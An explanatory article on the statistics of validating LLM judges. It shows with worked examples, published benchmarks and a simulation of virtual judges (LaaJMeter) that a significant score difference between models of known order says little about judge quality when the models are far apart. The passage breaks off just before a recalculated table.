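# Why significance tests on judge scores fail to reveal weak LLM judges: the role of the distance between the compared models

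## What is a significance test on judge scores supposed to show about the judge?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use LLM judges because human marking is slow and costly, and each time they change a model, they have a new batch of answers to mark from the benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one answer and gives it a number, for example from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers and picks the better one. In reference-guided scoring, it marks an answer against a reference answer. Pointwise scoring matters most for significance tests because it produces a set of scores for each model that can be averaged and compared.

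IBM uses a judge of this kind to evaluate a product that translates COBOL into Java. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge's seven-point scale, on which 1 means no attempt at a translation and 7 means a fully accurate and idiomatic one. The team uses the scores to compare versions of the translating model. To demonstrate the system, they planted three faults in one translation. The judge gave it a 5, the mark for minor errors. It found one fault, missed another, said the line containing the third was correct, and reported a problem that did not exist.

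The judge itself needs checking, which researchers call meta-evaluation. Getting the same verdict twice does not show that the verdict is right. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports on two judges in production use whose verdicts hardly changed between repeated runs (test–retest reliability above 0.95) but which had severe position bias, a tendency to favour an answer for its place in the prompt. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that an instrument can be reliable without being valid, meaning that it can consistently measure the wrong thing.

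The usual check is to compare the judge's scores with human ones. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) name correlation with human judgment as a popular method, but complain that many users skip it and assume that earlier studies on other tasks have already validated the judge. The comparison takes considerable effort in a specialised field. For *RECITE* (2026), a study of how well LLMs revise eligibility criteria, ten domain experts rated 160 outputs, which gave 200 pairs of human and machine ratings. Agreement between the judge and the experts was 0.69 on weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The experts' agreement with one another ranged from 0.53 to 0.82, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

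Many projects do not have ten experts. *LaajMeter* (Amram, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) gives code in legacy programming languages, legal documents and specialised science as examples of tasks where standard benchmarks fit badly and qualified people are rare and expensive. Some projects can afford only one expert. The team can then see which of two judges agrees more closely with the expert, but it cannot tell how closely a good judge should agree, because there is no second expert whose disagreement with the first would set the standard.

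### The check without labels

There is a way round the missing labels that looks quite sensible. The tester may not know how good any single answer is, but often knows which of two models is better on the whole, because one is much larger, say, or is a later version of the other. That one fact can stand in for the labels:

1. Take two models, one of them better than the other.
2. Let both answer the same test items.
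3. Let the judge score every answer.
4. Run a significance test on the two sets of scores.
5. Read a significant difference in favour of the better model as a sign of a good judge.

In other fields this is a known-groups test: a check of a measuring instrument by whether it separates two groups already known to differ. A depression questionnaire that gave patients in treatment the same scores as everyone else would be in trouble. Amram and colleagues state the expectation for LLM judges in the same spirit. A high-quality judge should produce a significant result, and a poor one may fail to detect the difference. (They state it in order to test it by simulation, and it does badly.)

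In the more familiar use of such a test, a researcher trusts the judge and wants to find out which model is better. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites several published papers that do this on raw judge scores and warns that the practice inflates false positives. In the label-free check, the researcher trusts the ordering of the models and wants to learn about the judge. The calculation is the same in both cases, and its result is about the models.

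### An example with eight items

Suppose a judge scores two models from 1 to 10 on eight items and gives these (invented) marks.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | 7 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Weaker model | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The better model leads by one point on average, but with only eight items, a different eight might have given a different result. A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that the judge would give both models the same mean score over all the items that could have been drawn. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a result counts as significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

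A paired t-test on the bottom row of the table tests whether the mean of the item-by-item differences is zero. The differences are all between 0 and 2, so a mean of 1.0 is large relative to their spread, and p is 0.007. If the judge gave the two models equal scores on average, about seven samples in a thousand would produce a result at least this extreme.

That p-value is two-sided, meaning it counts equally extreme results in either direction. A one-sided test counts only results in favour of the model that should win, which halves the p-value to 0.004. The choice matters near the significance threshold, where a two-sided 0.08 becomes a one-sided 0.04. A one-sided test is defensible in the label-free check because the expected winner is specified in advance. With a two-sided test, the sign of the difference has to be checked too, because a judge that consistently preferred the weaker model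 would also produce a small p-value.

An unpaired t-test on the same sixteen marks treats the two rows as unrelated samples, and the p-value rises to 0.23, far from significant. Item 6 was hard for both models and item 3 was easy for both. The unpaired test counts these differences in difficulty as noise, while the paired test cancels them by subtraction, which is why Arawjo recommends within-item comparisons. The judge therefore passes comfortably with the paired test and fails with the unpaired one, even though its marks are the same in both.

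A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability of a significant result when a real difference of a stated size exists. If the judge's true mean difference between the models were one point, and the differences varied as much as they do in the table, a paired test on eight items would reach significance about nine times in ten. With a true difference of half a point, it would reach significance a little more than one time in three. A judge could therefore fail the check just because the tester used too few items.

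### What the null hypothesis leaves out

The null hypothesis concerns the two models' mean scores, and the calculation includes no measure of the judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge had mixed up the items, so that item 6 received the pair of scores meant for item 1, item 3 received the pair meant for item 6, and so on through the table. The eight differences would be the same numbers in a different order, so the paired test would again give 0.007 and the unpaired test 0.23. But the scores would be nearly useless to a developer who wanted to know which answers were bad.

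Something similar can happen with real scores. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026), language models sorted 40 prompts into four tiers according to how much warrant there was for relying on a recommendation, and experts had assigned each prompt to a tier beforehand. The model gpt-4.1-nano came significantly closer to the experts' tiers than chance, with p = 0.043. It hit the exact tier for 30% of the prompts. Guessing among four tiers would hit about 25%, so the significant result goes with roughly two more exact matches than luck would supply. (On another test of the same data, for a trend across the tiers, p was 0.0504.)

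Even when a judge's scores differ in the right direction, the size of the difference may be wrong. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares an LLM judge with a human rater on 20 pairs of program texts, one raw and one refined by an LLM. Both preferred the refined version almost every time, but the judge's gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the human's. A significance test on the judge's scores could not have revealed this discrepancy. With only one human rater, it is hard to say whether the judge or the human was wrong.

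In most research, the null hypothesis could plausibly be true, so rejecting it is informative. In the label-free check, the tester chose the models because they differ, so a significant result can only tell us something new about the judge. How much it tells us depends on how often a poor judge would also pass. The 0.05 threshold limits that rate only for a judge whose mean scores for the two models are truly equal, as they would be if it scored at random. A pass is therefore decent evidence that the judge doesn't score at random, but most poor judges do better than that.

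### StatABench: seven differences, one sign

*StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of statistical analysis for LLMs, provides a published example of the check. One part contains 30 open-ended projects adapted from modelling competitions, with no standard answers. AI agents write a report on each project, and Gemini 3 Pro, a model from Google DeepMind, marks the reports on seven criteria.

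To test whether this judge could tell strong work from weak, the team sampled three of the projects and gave them to two models "of clearly different capacity", Qwen3-235B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, in the same agent framework. They then averaged the judge's scores over the three projects, so each model had one score per criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Criterion | Qwen3-235B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Difference |
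|---|---|---|---|
| Structural coherency | 0.517 | 0.333 | 0.184 |
| Modelling groundedness | 0.467 | 0.300 | 0.167 |
| Data groundedness | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Analysis groundedness | 0.500 | 0.233 | 0.267 |
| Innovativeness | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| Practicality and scientific validity | 0.833 | 0.450 | 0.383 |
| Result interpretation and bias | 0.850 | 0.667 | 0.183 |

Zhu and colleagues ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on these seven pairs. This relative of the paired t-test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. Its null hypothesis is that the differences lie symmetrically around zero, so each is as likely to be negative as positive. The test gave p = 0.016. They call this significant "despite the small sample size" and read it as support for the reliability of their evaluation protocol.

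Under the null hypothesis, seven differences can have 2⁷ = 128 equally likely patterns of plus and minus. Every difference in the table is positive, and the only equally extreme pattern is the one with seven minuses. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/128, or about 0.016, the smallest that seven pairs can give. Dividing every difference in the table by a hundred would not change it, because the signs and ranks would stay the same. The p-value shows only that the judge preferred the larger model on all seven criteria.

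Even that conclusion is weaker than it seems, because the count of 128 equally likely patterns assumes that the seven differences are independent. They all came from one judge reading the same three pairs of reports. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes how LLM judges often conflate separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance. If a single overall impression determined all seven signs, they would always match, even under the null hypothesis, where the test puts the probability of a match at 1 in 64. Treating the three projects as the observations would avoid this problem, but three pairs allow only eight patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 2/8, or 0.25.

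Zhu and colleagues went further than most benchmark papers do by running a Wilcoxon test, since Arawjo notes that only 16% of more than 400 such papers report any statistics. They also compared their judge with human raters. They chose Gemini 3 Pro because its average agreement with the raters was 0.51 on Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for several raters, against 0.25 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Grok-4. Unlike the significance test, this comparison shows how well the judge agrees with people on each criterion. On reports from one of their two agent frameworks, agreement ranged from 0.70 for modelling groundedness down to 0.09 for practicality and scientific validity. Practicality also has the largest difference in the table above, so the judge separated the two models most widely on a criterion where, for at least one set of reports, it hardly agreed with people.

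### Related checks

Other teams have tested judges on outputs whose quality order is known, but without using a p-value to decide whether a judge is good. In *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025), Fandina, Farchi and colleagues at IBM built sets of three outputs in descending order of quality, in some cases by giving the task to weaker models. They then counted how often a judge's scores put two outputs in the right order, with ties counting as failures. Early rounds use large differences in quality to weed out the weakest judges, and later rounds use smaller ones. This design assumes that large differences are easy to see.

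Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, found no suitable safety benchmark in Norwegian, so they had no labels. Their tool, SimpleAudit, has one LLM probe a model with questions and another judge how safe the replies are. To validate it, they took models of three sizes, paired each with an altered copy that no longer tended to refuse harmful requests, and ran the tool ten times on every model. They then used the Mann–Whitney U statistic, from a rank test for unpaired groups, to compute the probability that a run of the safe model outscores a run of its altered copy. This probability was between 0.89 and 1.00 in every configuration with the judges they considered reliable.

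Besides the separation, they required that the model under test account for more of the variation in scores than the judge or the questioner did, and that scores stabilize over repeated runs. But they call passing all three requirements "necessary but not sufficient" for claims about a model in use. As a next step, they propose running the procedure on deliberately degenerate scoring tools because, they argue, its value depends on whether it can reject tools as well as admit them.

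## How does a poor judge reach significance when the gap is large?

If a judge's errors are purely random, its chance of passing the label-free check follows from the formula for the t-statistic. The t-statistic is the mean difference between the two models' scores divided by its standard error, which measures how much that mean would vary from one sample of items to the next. In the example with eight items, the mean difference was 1.0 and the standard deviation of the differences was 0.76. The standard error is therefore 0.76/√8 = 0.27, and t is 1.0/0.27 = 3.7.

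A larger mean difference, less scatter or more items will raise t, and a higher t means a smaller p-value. Only the scatter depends on how noisy the judge is. As a result, even a poor judge may detect the difference if the models are too far apart, as Amram and colleagues warn.

### The expected t

Suppose the judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus a random error. The errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ_J (the judge noise). On each item, the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers is then the true difference in quality plus the difference between the two errors.

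Averaged over many items, the errors vanish and the true gap Δ remains. A judge of this kind reports the right gap on average, however noisy it is. The noise shows up in the scatter. The true differences vary from item to item with standard deviation σ_Δ, and each of the two errors adds a variance of σ_J², because variances of independent quantities add up even when the quantities are subtracted. The item-by-item differences therefore have variance σ_Δ² + 2σ_J². Dividing by the number of items n and taking the square root gives the standard error of their mean, and dividing Δ by that gives the expected t:

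δ = √n·Δ / √(σ_Δ² + 2σ_J²)

The term σ_Δ is there because a better model's lead varies from item to item. The model may be far ahead on hard items and level on easy ones, and it may occasionally give a bad answer to a question it usually answers well. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first source data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and the second prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Both come from the models and the items, so they would remain even with a perfect judge.

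Judge quality affects the test statistic only through σ_J, in the denominator. The gap between the models is in the numerator and is limited only by the length of the scale, so a large enough gap can produce a significant result despite almost any amount of noise.

Strictly, δ is a noncentrality parameter. For normally distributed data, the t-statistic exactly follows a noncentral t-distribution whose parameter is √n times the effect size (the mean divided by the standard deviation), as given in *Estimating the proportion of true null hypotheses with application in microarray data* (Biswas, 2019). The average t is higher than δ, by less than 1% with 100 items and by about 12% with eight.

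The formula assumes that a judge's errors on the two answers to an item are independent. If the judge misreads a question, however, it may mark both answers too low, and that shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the two errors have correlation r, 2σ_J² becomes 2σ_J²(1 − r). A judge with positively correlated errors therefore passes the check more easily than the formula predicts, although its individual scores are no more accurate.

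### Two judges and a hundred items

In an example benchmark of 100 items, the two models have σ_Δ = 1, a good judge has noise of 1 point, and a poor judge has noise of 5. The scale must be wide, such as the 0 to 30 scale that Amram and colleagues use, because noise of 5 points would hardly fit on a scale from 1 to 10. If each judge scored the same answer twice, the poor judge's two scores would differ by 5.6 points on average and the good judge's by 1.1.

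The denominator of δ is √(1 + 2) = 1.7 for the good judge and √(1 + 50) = 7.1 for the poor one. The poor judge's own noise therefore accounts for 50 of the 51 units of variance in its score differences.

A judge passes a one-sided test at the 0.05 level if its t statistic is above about 1.66. The probability of passing, which is the power of the test, is close to Φ(δ − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

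| Gap | δ, good judge | δ, poor judge | Good judge passes | Poor judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

At a gap of half a point, the significance test works fairly well, because the good judge nearly always passes and the poor one usually fails. At a gap of 2 points, the poor judge passes seven times out of eight, although it scores the better model's answer higher on only 61% of the items, compared with 50% by chance. A small tendency in the right direction is enough for significance when it is repeated over a hundred items.

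The good judge's advantage disappears at large gaps because the probability of reaching significance cannot exceed 1. From one set of items to another, t varies around δ by about one unit in either direction (somewhat more when δ is large). Once δ is about two units above the threshold, a judge passes the test nearly every time, and increasing δ further makes almost no difference. The good judge reaches this point at a gap of about 0.6 and the poor judge at about 2.6, so both pass nearly every time when the gap is larger than 2.6.

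*The Behavior of the P-Value When the Alternative Hypothesis is True* (Hung, O'Neill and colleagues, 1997), a medical statistics paper, gives a more general result about how p-values vary between experiments when a treatment works. If the test statistic is normally distributed, the distribution of the p-value depends only on √n times the effect size, which here is δ. Two judges with the same δ therefore produce p-values with the same distribution. Because the poor judge's denominator is 4.1 times the good judge's, its p-values at a gap of 2.06 have the same distribution as the good judge's at a gap of 0.5. A tester who knows that one model is better, but not by how much, can't tell which judge produced a given p-value.

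### Trading items for gap

Since δ contains √n·Δ, quadrupling the number of items changes δ as much as doubling the gap, provided σ_Δ stays the same. At a gap of 0.5, the poor judge reaches significance 17% of the time with 100 items, 40% with 400, 88% with 1,600 and 99% with 3,600. These percentages match those in the table, where the gap increases instead of the number of items.

The poor judge's variance is 17 times the good judge's (51 versus 3), so with 17 times as many items it passes the significance test exactly as often, whatever the gap between the compared models.

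Benchmarks large enough to help a poor judge reach significance are common. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 software problems. At a gap of 1, the poor judge would pass 93% of the time on 500 items, compared with 40% on 100. A larger benchmark is better for comparing two models because it finds real differences that a smaller one would miss. But it also makes the test easier for a poor judge to pass, so passing is weaker evidence that the judge is good.

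Other improvements in method can also raise the test statistic without improving the judge. Wang compares two training runs on SWE-bench Verified that began from the same model. With one prediction per question, the difference between them has a z-score (the large-sample counterpart of t) of 1.7. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints, which are saved stages of training, raises it to 3.5. These scores measured correctness without an LLM judge. If a judge had marked the answers, a tester could easily have taken the 3.5 as evidence that the judge was good.

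Wang also excludes from the noise plots any pair of models that differ by more than five standard errors, calling such comparisons pointless because the difference is not in doubt. The label-free check relies on such pairs. In the example, a gap of 1 is enough to put the good judge beyond five standard errors.

In practice, σ_Δ may not stay the same, because models that are further apart may also differ more unevenly. Suppose σ_Δ rises from 1 to 3 when the gap widens to 3. The good judge's δ is then 9.0 instead of 17.3. The poor judge's δ falls only from 4.2 to 3.9, because the judge's own noise already dominates the denominator. Both judges still pass the significance test, but their δ values are closer together.

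Averaging repeated verdicts makes the score for each answer more accurate, whereas adding items does not. If the poor judge scores every answer 25 times and the tester averages the scores, the noise falls from 5 to 5/√25 = 1, the same as the good judge's. The higher pass rate then reflects more accurate scores.

Averaging repeated scores works only if the repeats contain fresh errors. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, scored the same answers three times with each of nine judges and at first found almost no variation between repeats. The service that handled the requests had cached the replies, so 99.8% of the repeats were copies of the first response. A tester who estimated σ_J from such data would conclude that the judge had almost no noise. Some errors also recur in every repeat even without caching, and averaging does not reduce them.

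Anand's measurements also show that the formula for δ is inadequate when a judge's errors are not just noise. From 350,000 judgments on a scale from 0 to 5, Anand estimated that the smallest difference between two models that a single judge could reliably detect with 30 items was between 0.58 and 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark. With infinitely many items it would still be between 0.40 and 1.09 points, whereas it would be zero if judge errors were only noise. The remainder comes from what Anand calls the system-by-judge term, which reflects a judge consistently scoring a particular model higher or lower than other judges do. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one, which makes this disagreement larger than it would be in a panel of current models. The formula for δ omits this kind of error, which is a differential bias. Adding items will eventually let a noisy judge reach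 significance, but if the judge is biased, it may only increase the statistical certainty of a wrong answer.

### A judge that compresses the scale

Many judges use only part of the scale. Suppose a judge turns every true difference of one point into a difference of k points, with k less than 1, and adds its usual noise. The gap in its scores is kΔ and the spread of the item differences is kσ_Δ. Putting these into the formula and dividing top and bottom by k gives

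δ = √n·Δ / √(σ_Δ² + 2(σ_J/k)²)

Compression therefore has the same effect as multiplying the noise by 1/k. A judge with a noise of 1 that compresses five points of quality into one has an effective noise of 5, so it has the same δ as the poor judge at every gap. Like the poor judge, it would fail the significance test at a gap of 0.5 and pass at a gap of 3.

Pass-or-fail judges also shrink the differences between models. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If one model is correct 10 percentage points more often than another, the judge accepts its answers only 5 points more often, because the gap is multiplied by the difference between the two rates (0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5). *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes judges by these two rates in tests of a model's failure rate, and finds that the probability of missing a real effect depends on how reliable the judge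 is. So the premise of the label-free check, that a worse judge is less likely to reach significance, is correct when other things are equal.

The t-test cannot detect one form of compression, whatever the gap. If a judge's noise shrinks by the same factor as its differences, k cancels and δ stays the same. In the extreme case, a judge with no noise that divides every true difference by ten has a δ of 5 at a gap of 0.5, well above the good judge's 2.9. It would pass the test almost every time while reporting a gap of 0.05. This is harmless for ranking models, but it would badly mislead anyone who needs to know how much better one model is.

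### What a pass is worth

*On the use of receiver operating characteristic curve analysis* treats a significance test like a medical diagnostic test. Power corresponds to sensitivity, the rate at which the test finds real cases, and the significance level to the false-positive rate. In the label-free check, the false positive that matters is a poor judge passing, which happens at rates from 0.17 to 0.99 in the example.

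The strength of a pass as evidence that a judge is good is the probability that a good judge passes divided by the probability that a poor one does. This ratio is 0.89/0.17, or about 5, at a gap of 0.5. It falls to 2.5 at a gap of 1, to 1.1 at a gap of 2, and to 1 at a gap of 3, where a pass gives no evidence of whether the judge is good or poor.

Suppose the tester starts out thinking that the judge is equally likely to be the good one or the poor one. If the judge passes the test at a gap of 0.5, the probability that it is the good one rises to 84%. A pass raises that probability to 71% at a gap of 1 and to 53% at a gap of 2, but leaves it at 50% at a gap of 3.

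A judge that scores at random passes 5% of the time whatever the gap, and the ratio against it is 18 at a gap of 0.5 and 20 at the wider gaps. Widening the gap therefore makes the check slightly better at ruling out a useless judge but much worse at ruling out a poor one. The poor judge is usually the more relevant alternative, because a tester who has looked at a few of the judge's scores will seldom suspect it of scoring at random.

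A pass is also less informative when the models are too close together. With these two judges and 100 items, a pass is most informative at a gap of around 0.4, where the good judge is 5.4 times as likely to pass as the poor one. At a gap of 0.1, the good judge passes only 14% of the time and the poor one 7%, so the ratio falls to about 2. With 1,600 items, the best gap would be around 0.1. To choose the best gap, the tester would need to know both the gap between the models and how noisy the judges are, but a tester who already knew how noisy the judges were wouldn't need the check.

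At a gap of 0.5, the poor judge is nearly eight times as likely as the good one to fail the significance test, so a failure is somewhat stronger evidence against a judge than a pass is in its favour. The difference is much larger at a gap of 1, where the poor judge fails 60% of the time and the good one about twice in 100,000 trials. At a gap of 3, even the poor judge fails only about once in 190 trials, so a failure suggests a judge worse than either. It could be a judge with noise of 10, which would fail about a third of the time, or one that scores at random, which would fail 95% of the time.

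When the gap is wide, nearly every judge passes, so the tester should expect a pass and learns little from getting one. A failure is more informative, because only a very bad judge is likely to fail.

I would not take the figure of two in 100,000 literally, and a tester shouldn't either, because at those odds a mistake in the set-up is a more likely explanation than bad luck.

Anand found that some reasoning models used as judges returned empty replies because the output limit was only long enough for a score. A judge that fails to reach significance when the gap is large may have a similar fault, or the gap may be smaller than the tester assumed. The failure is strong evidence against the judge only if the tester has good reason to believe that the models are far apart on the items tested.

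### The t-statistic and the verdict

The two judges' data still differ at a wide gap. At a gap of 3, the good judge's t is around 17 and the poor judge's is around 4. A tester who reports only that both results are significant loses this difference.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has long objected to reducing test results to a binary cut-off. In her account of severity, Mayo (2019) uses the particular outcome to work out which discrepancies from the null hypothesis the data warrant. Her example is a test of whether a mean exceeds 150, with a standard error of 2. An observed mean of 155 is significant, but the useful question is how far above 150 the true mean must be. The claim that it exceeds 151 has a severity of 0.97, because if the true mean were only 151, a sample mean below 155 would occur 97% of the time.

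The same calculation distinguishes the two judges. Suppose the gap is 2 and each judge reports a mean difference of exactly 2. Both results are significant, but the standard error is 0.17 for the good judge and 0.71 for the poor one. The claim that the difference exceeds 1.5 points therefore has a severity of 0.998 with the good judge's scores and 0.76 with the poor judge's. Severity still concerns the models, but unlike the significance verdict, it continues to reflect the judge's noise when the gap is wide.

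However, a t-statistic alone does not show how good a judge is. The poor judge typically produces a t of 2.8 when the gap is 2, and the good judge typically produces the same t when the gap is only 0.49. To compare judges by their t-statistics, the tester would at least have to give them the same models and the same items. The standard deviation of the score differences is more informative here. It is 7.1 for the poor judge and 1.7 for the good one, and the tester has to calculate it anyway to get t.

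### The average p-value

Researchers who repeat or simulate the check often report an average p-value. This too follows from δ. In *P-Values as Random Variables; Expected P-Values* (1997; published in *The American Statistician* in 1999), Sackrowitz and Samuel-Cahn proposed the expected p-value as a measure of a test's performance that doesn't depend on the significance level. Vexler and Yu, in *To t-Test or not To t-test?*, credit them with proving that the expected p-value equals the probability that a test statistic drawn under the null hypothesis is at least as large as an independent one drawn from the true distribution.

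With 100 items, both statistics are close to normal with a variance of 1. The one drawn under the null hypothesis has a mean of 0 and the other a mean of δ. Their difference is then normal with mean −δ and variance 2, and the probability that it is above zero gives the expected one-sided p-value:

E(p) = Φ(−δ/√2)

For an effect size of one third, Hung and colleagues report a mean p-value of 0.181 with 15 observations, 0.098 with 30, 0.034 with 60 and 0.018 with 80. The formula gives the same values to within rounding.

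| Gap | Mean p, good judge | Mean p, poor judge | Median p, poor judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 1 | below 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 2 | below 0.0001 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| 3 | below 0.0001 | 0.0015 | below 0.0001 |

The 0.31 in the first row means that a judge scoring at random would get a higher t-statistic than the poor judge in 31% of trials. At a gap of 3, this would happen in about one trial in 670.

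The expected p-value can also be read as one minus the power averaged over all significance levels from 0 to 1 (Vexler, 2020, *Valid p-Values and Expectations of p-Values Revisited*). For the poor judge at a gap of 0.5, this average power is 0.69, but the power at the 0.05 level is 0.17. The average mostly covers levels that nobody would use, a drawback that Vexler and Yu point out themselves.

An average p-value also does not show how much the individual p-values vary. Most are small, but a few large ones pull up the mean. Hung and colleagues show that in a study with 90% power, half of all p-values are at or below about 0.001, while one in twenty is above 0.10. The poor judge's p-values have a similar spread at a gap of 2. Their mean is 0.024, which is below 0.05, and their median is about a ninth of the mean, yet the judge still fails the significance check one time in eight.

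## What did the simulation with virtual judges find?

In the example above, each judge's typical error is the same size on every item. Real judges are less consistent. One may score most of a benchmark well but go wrong whenever a particular command appears in the code. In August 2025, Amram and colleagues at IBM Research simulated judges of this kind and ran t-tests on their scores. Their framework is called LaaJMeter, where LaaJ stands for "LLM as a judge".

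The study used a simulation because testing whether a t-test recognises good judges requires judges of known quality, and measuring the quality of real judges takes the expert labels that the project lacks. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true quality of every answer and the size of each judge's errors, and so knows the correct order of the judges from the start. If a measure can't recover that order under these conditions, there is little reason to trust it on real judges.

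### Forty-one models made of scores

The example task is translating code from an old programming language, which the paper does not name, into a modern one. Three of the paper's five authors also worked on the COBOL-to-Java evaluation system that Froimovich and colleagues describe. However, that system's judge uses a seven-point scale, while the simulated scores run from 0 to 30.

The simulation uses numbers in place of language models and code to translate. Each item is a number from 1 to 100 (the team's benchmarks typically have 100 items), and each virtual model is a list of 100 true scores, one per item. The team drew the scores of the first model, M0, from the distribution of scores that one of its own judges had given on the real task.

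They then made a slightly better model by moving every score up or down by one point. Each score had a fixed probability of going up, about three quarters, so that the average rose by half a point. They adjusted this probability to allow for scores that had already reached 0 or 30. Twenty such steps up from M0 and twenty down gave 41 models. The distance between two models is the number of steps between them, so models at distance 4 differ by 2 points on average.

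A model one step ahead of another is therefore worse on about a quarter of the items. This is realistic, because a new version of a real model usually fails at a few things the previous version could do.

The "true" scores come from a judge, even though the purpose is to check judges. This hardly affects a paired t-test, because subtracting one model's score from the other's removes each item's starting score. Only scores near the ends of the scale are affected, since they have less room to move.

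### Ten judges in a known order

Amram and colleagues made 20 of the 100 items simple, meaning that every judge scores them well. They divided the other 80 into ten sets of eight, each representing a feature of the code that can cause a judge to make mistakes. Judge L1 has trouble with one set, L2 with two, and so on up to L10, which has trouble with all ten. The simulation picks these sets at random for each judge.

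On an item without trouble, the judge's score is the true score plus a small random error from N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean zero. On a troublesome set, the random error comes from N(0,5) instead. The judge also has a bias on each such set, drawn once from N(0,2) and applied to all eight items, so it might mark the whole set three points too high.

If the second number in each bracket is a standard deviation, L1's scores differ from the true score by 1.1 points on average and L10's by 3.6. L10 is a poor judge of single answers, because its average error is as large as the difference between models seven steps apart.

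A judge's bias on a set is the same for every model. If a judge scores a set three points too high, it does so for both models being compared, and the three points cancel when the scores are subtracted. A paired t-test therefore can't detect this bias, however large it is. In such a test, the ten judges differ only in the number of items with high noise, which is 8 for L1, 40 for L5 and 80 for L10.

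### The p-values

Amram and colleagues ran t-tests on the scores each judge gave to pairs of models at distances from 1 to 10. These are the p-values for the best judge, a middling one and the worst, at the four smallest distances.

| Distance | Gap in points | L1 | L5 | L10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

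From distance 5 on, the p-value is 0.00 for all ten judges. Of the 100 entries in the full table, 74 are 0.00.

The team points out that every judge reaches significance at distances greater than 2, even L10. They conclude that the t-test "lacks sensitivity to LaaJ quality" and is unsuitable for meta-evaluation in this context. (L10's entry at distance 3 is 0.05 after rounding, so it may lie on either side of the threshold.)

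The lower part of the table was almost bound to come out as it did. The virtual judges' errors either average to zero or affect both models equally, so even L10 must reach significance once the gap between the models is wide enough. The simulation is mainly useful for showing how soon this happens with noise of a size that the team considers realistic, which is within three or four steps, or 2 points on a scale of 30.

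The first two rows look quite different. At distance 1, the p-values rise from 0.07 for L1 to 0.29 for L10. They rank the ten judges correctly except for one tie (L5 and L6) and one small reversal (L8 is 0.01 above L9). At distance 2, L1 to L5 are below 0.05, L7 is at 0.05, and L6, L8, L9 and L10 are above it. From that row alone, the t-test with the usual threshold would seem a decent way to tell the better half of the judges from the worse half.

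In this simulation, the t-test is sensitive to judge quality only over a short range of distances. With the usual threshold, all ten judges fail at distance 1, about half pass at distance 2, and nearly all pass at distance 3. The conclusion that the test lacks sensitivity holds for most of the table, but not for its top two rows.

Amram and colleagues are stricter with the t-test than with another measure in the same paper, the share of items on which the judge prefers the better model's answer. That share also depends on the distance between the models, but they respond by recommending a careful estimate of the distance rather than dropping the measure. This difference is defensible because the share keeps changing across the whole table, whereas the p-values soon become indistinguishable. Still, the objection to the t-test is that its useful range is narrow, which is a weaker objection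 than saying it has no sensitivity.

### Recalculating the table

The paper gives no formula for its p-values, but one follows from the simulation's design. A paired t-test is a one-sample test on the differences, as the statistics textbook by Navarro and Foxcroft points out. The expected t therefore depends only on the mean and variance of those differences, and both are determined by how the team built the models and judges.

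The mean difference at distance d is 0.5d. A single step changes a score by +1 with probability 3/4 and by −1 with probability 1/4, which has a variance of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so d steps have a variance of 0.75d. Two low-noise errors add a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and two high-noise errors add 25 + 25 = 50. If f is the fraction of items with high noise (0.08 for L1, 0.16 for L2 and so on up to 0.8 for L10), the average variance from the judge is 2(1 − f) + 50f. With 100 items, √n is 10, and the expected t is

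δ = 5d / √(0.75d + 2(1 − f) + 50f)

This ignores the scores that get stuck at 0 or 30. For L1 at distance 1, the variance is 0.75 + 1.84 + 4 = 6.59 and δ is 1.9. For L10, the variance is 0.75 + 0.4 + 40 = 41.15 and δ is 0.8.

The expected one-sided p-value is Φ(−δ/√2), as in the example with two judges. The table lists this value for the same three virtual judges, along with the probability that a single one-sided test at the 0.05 level is significant.

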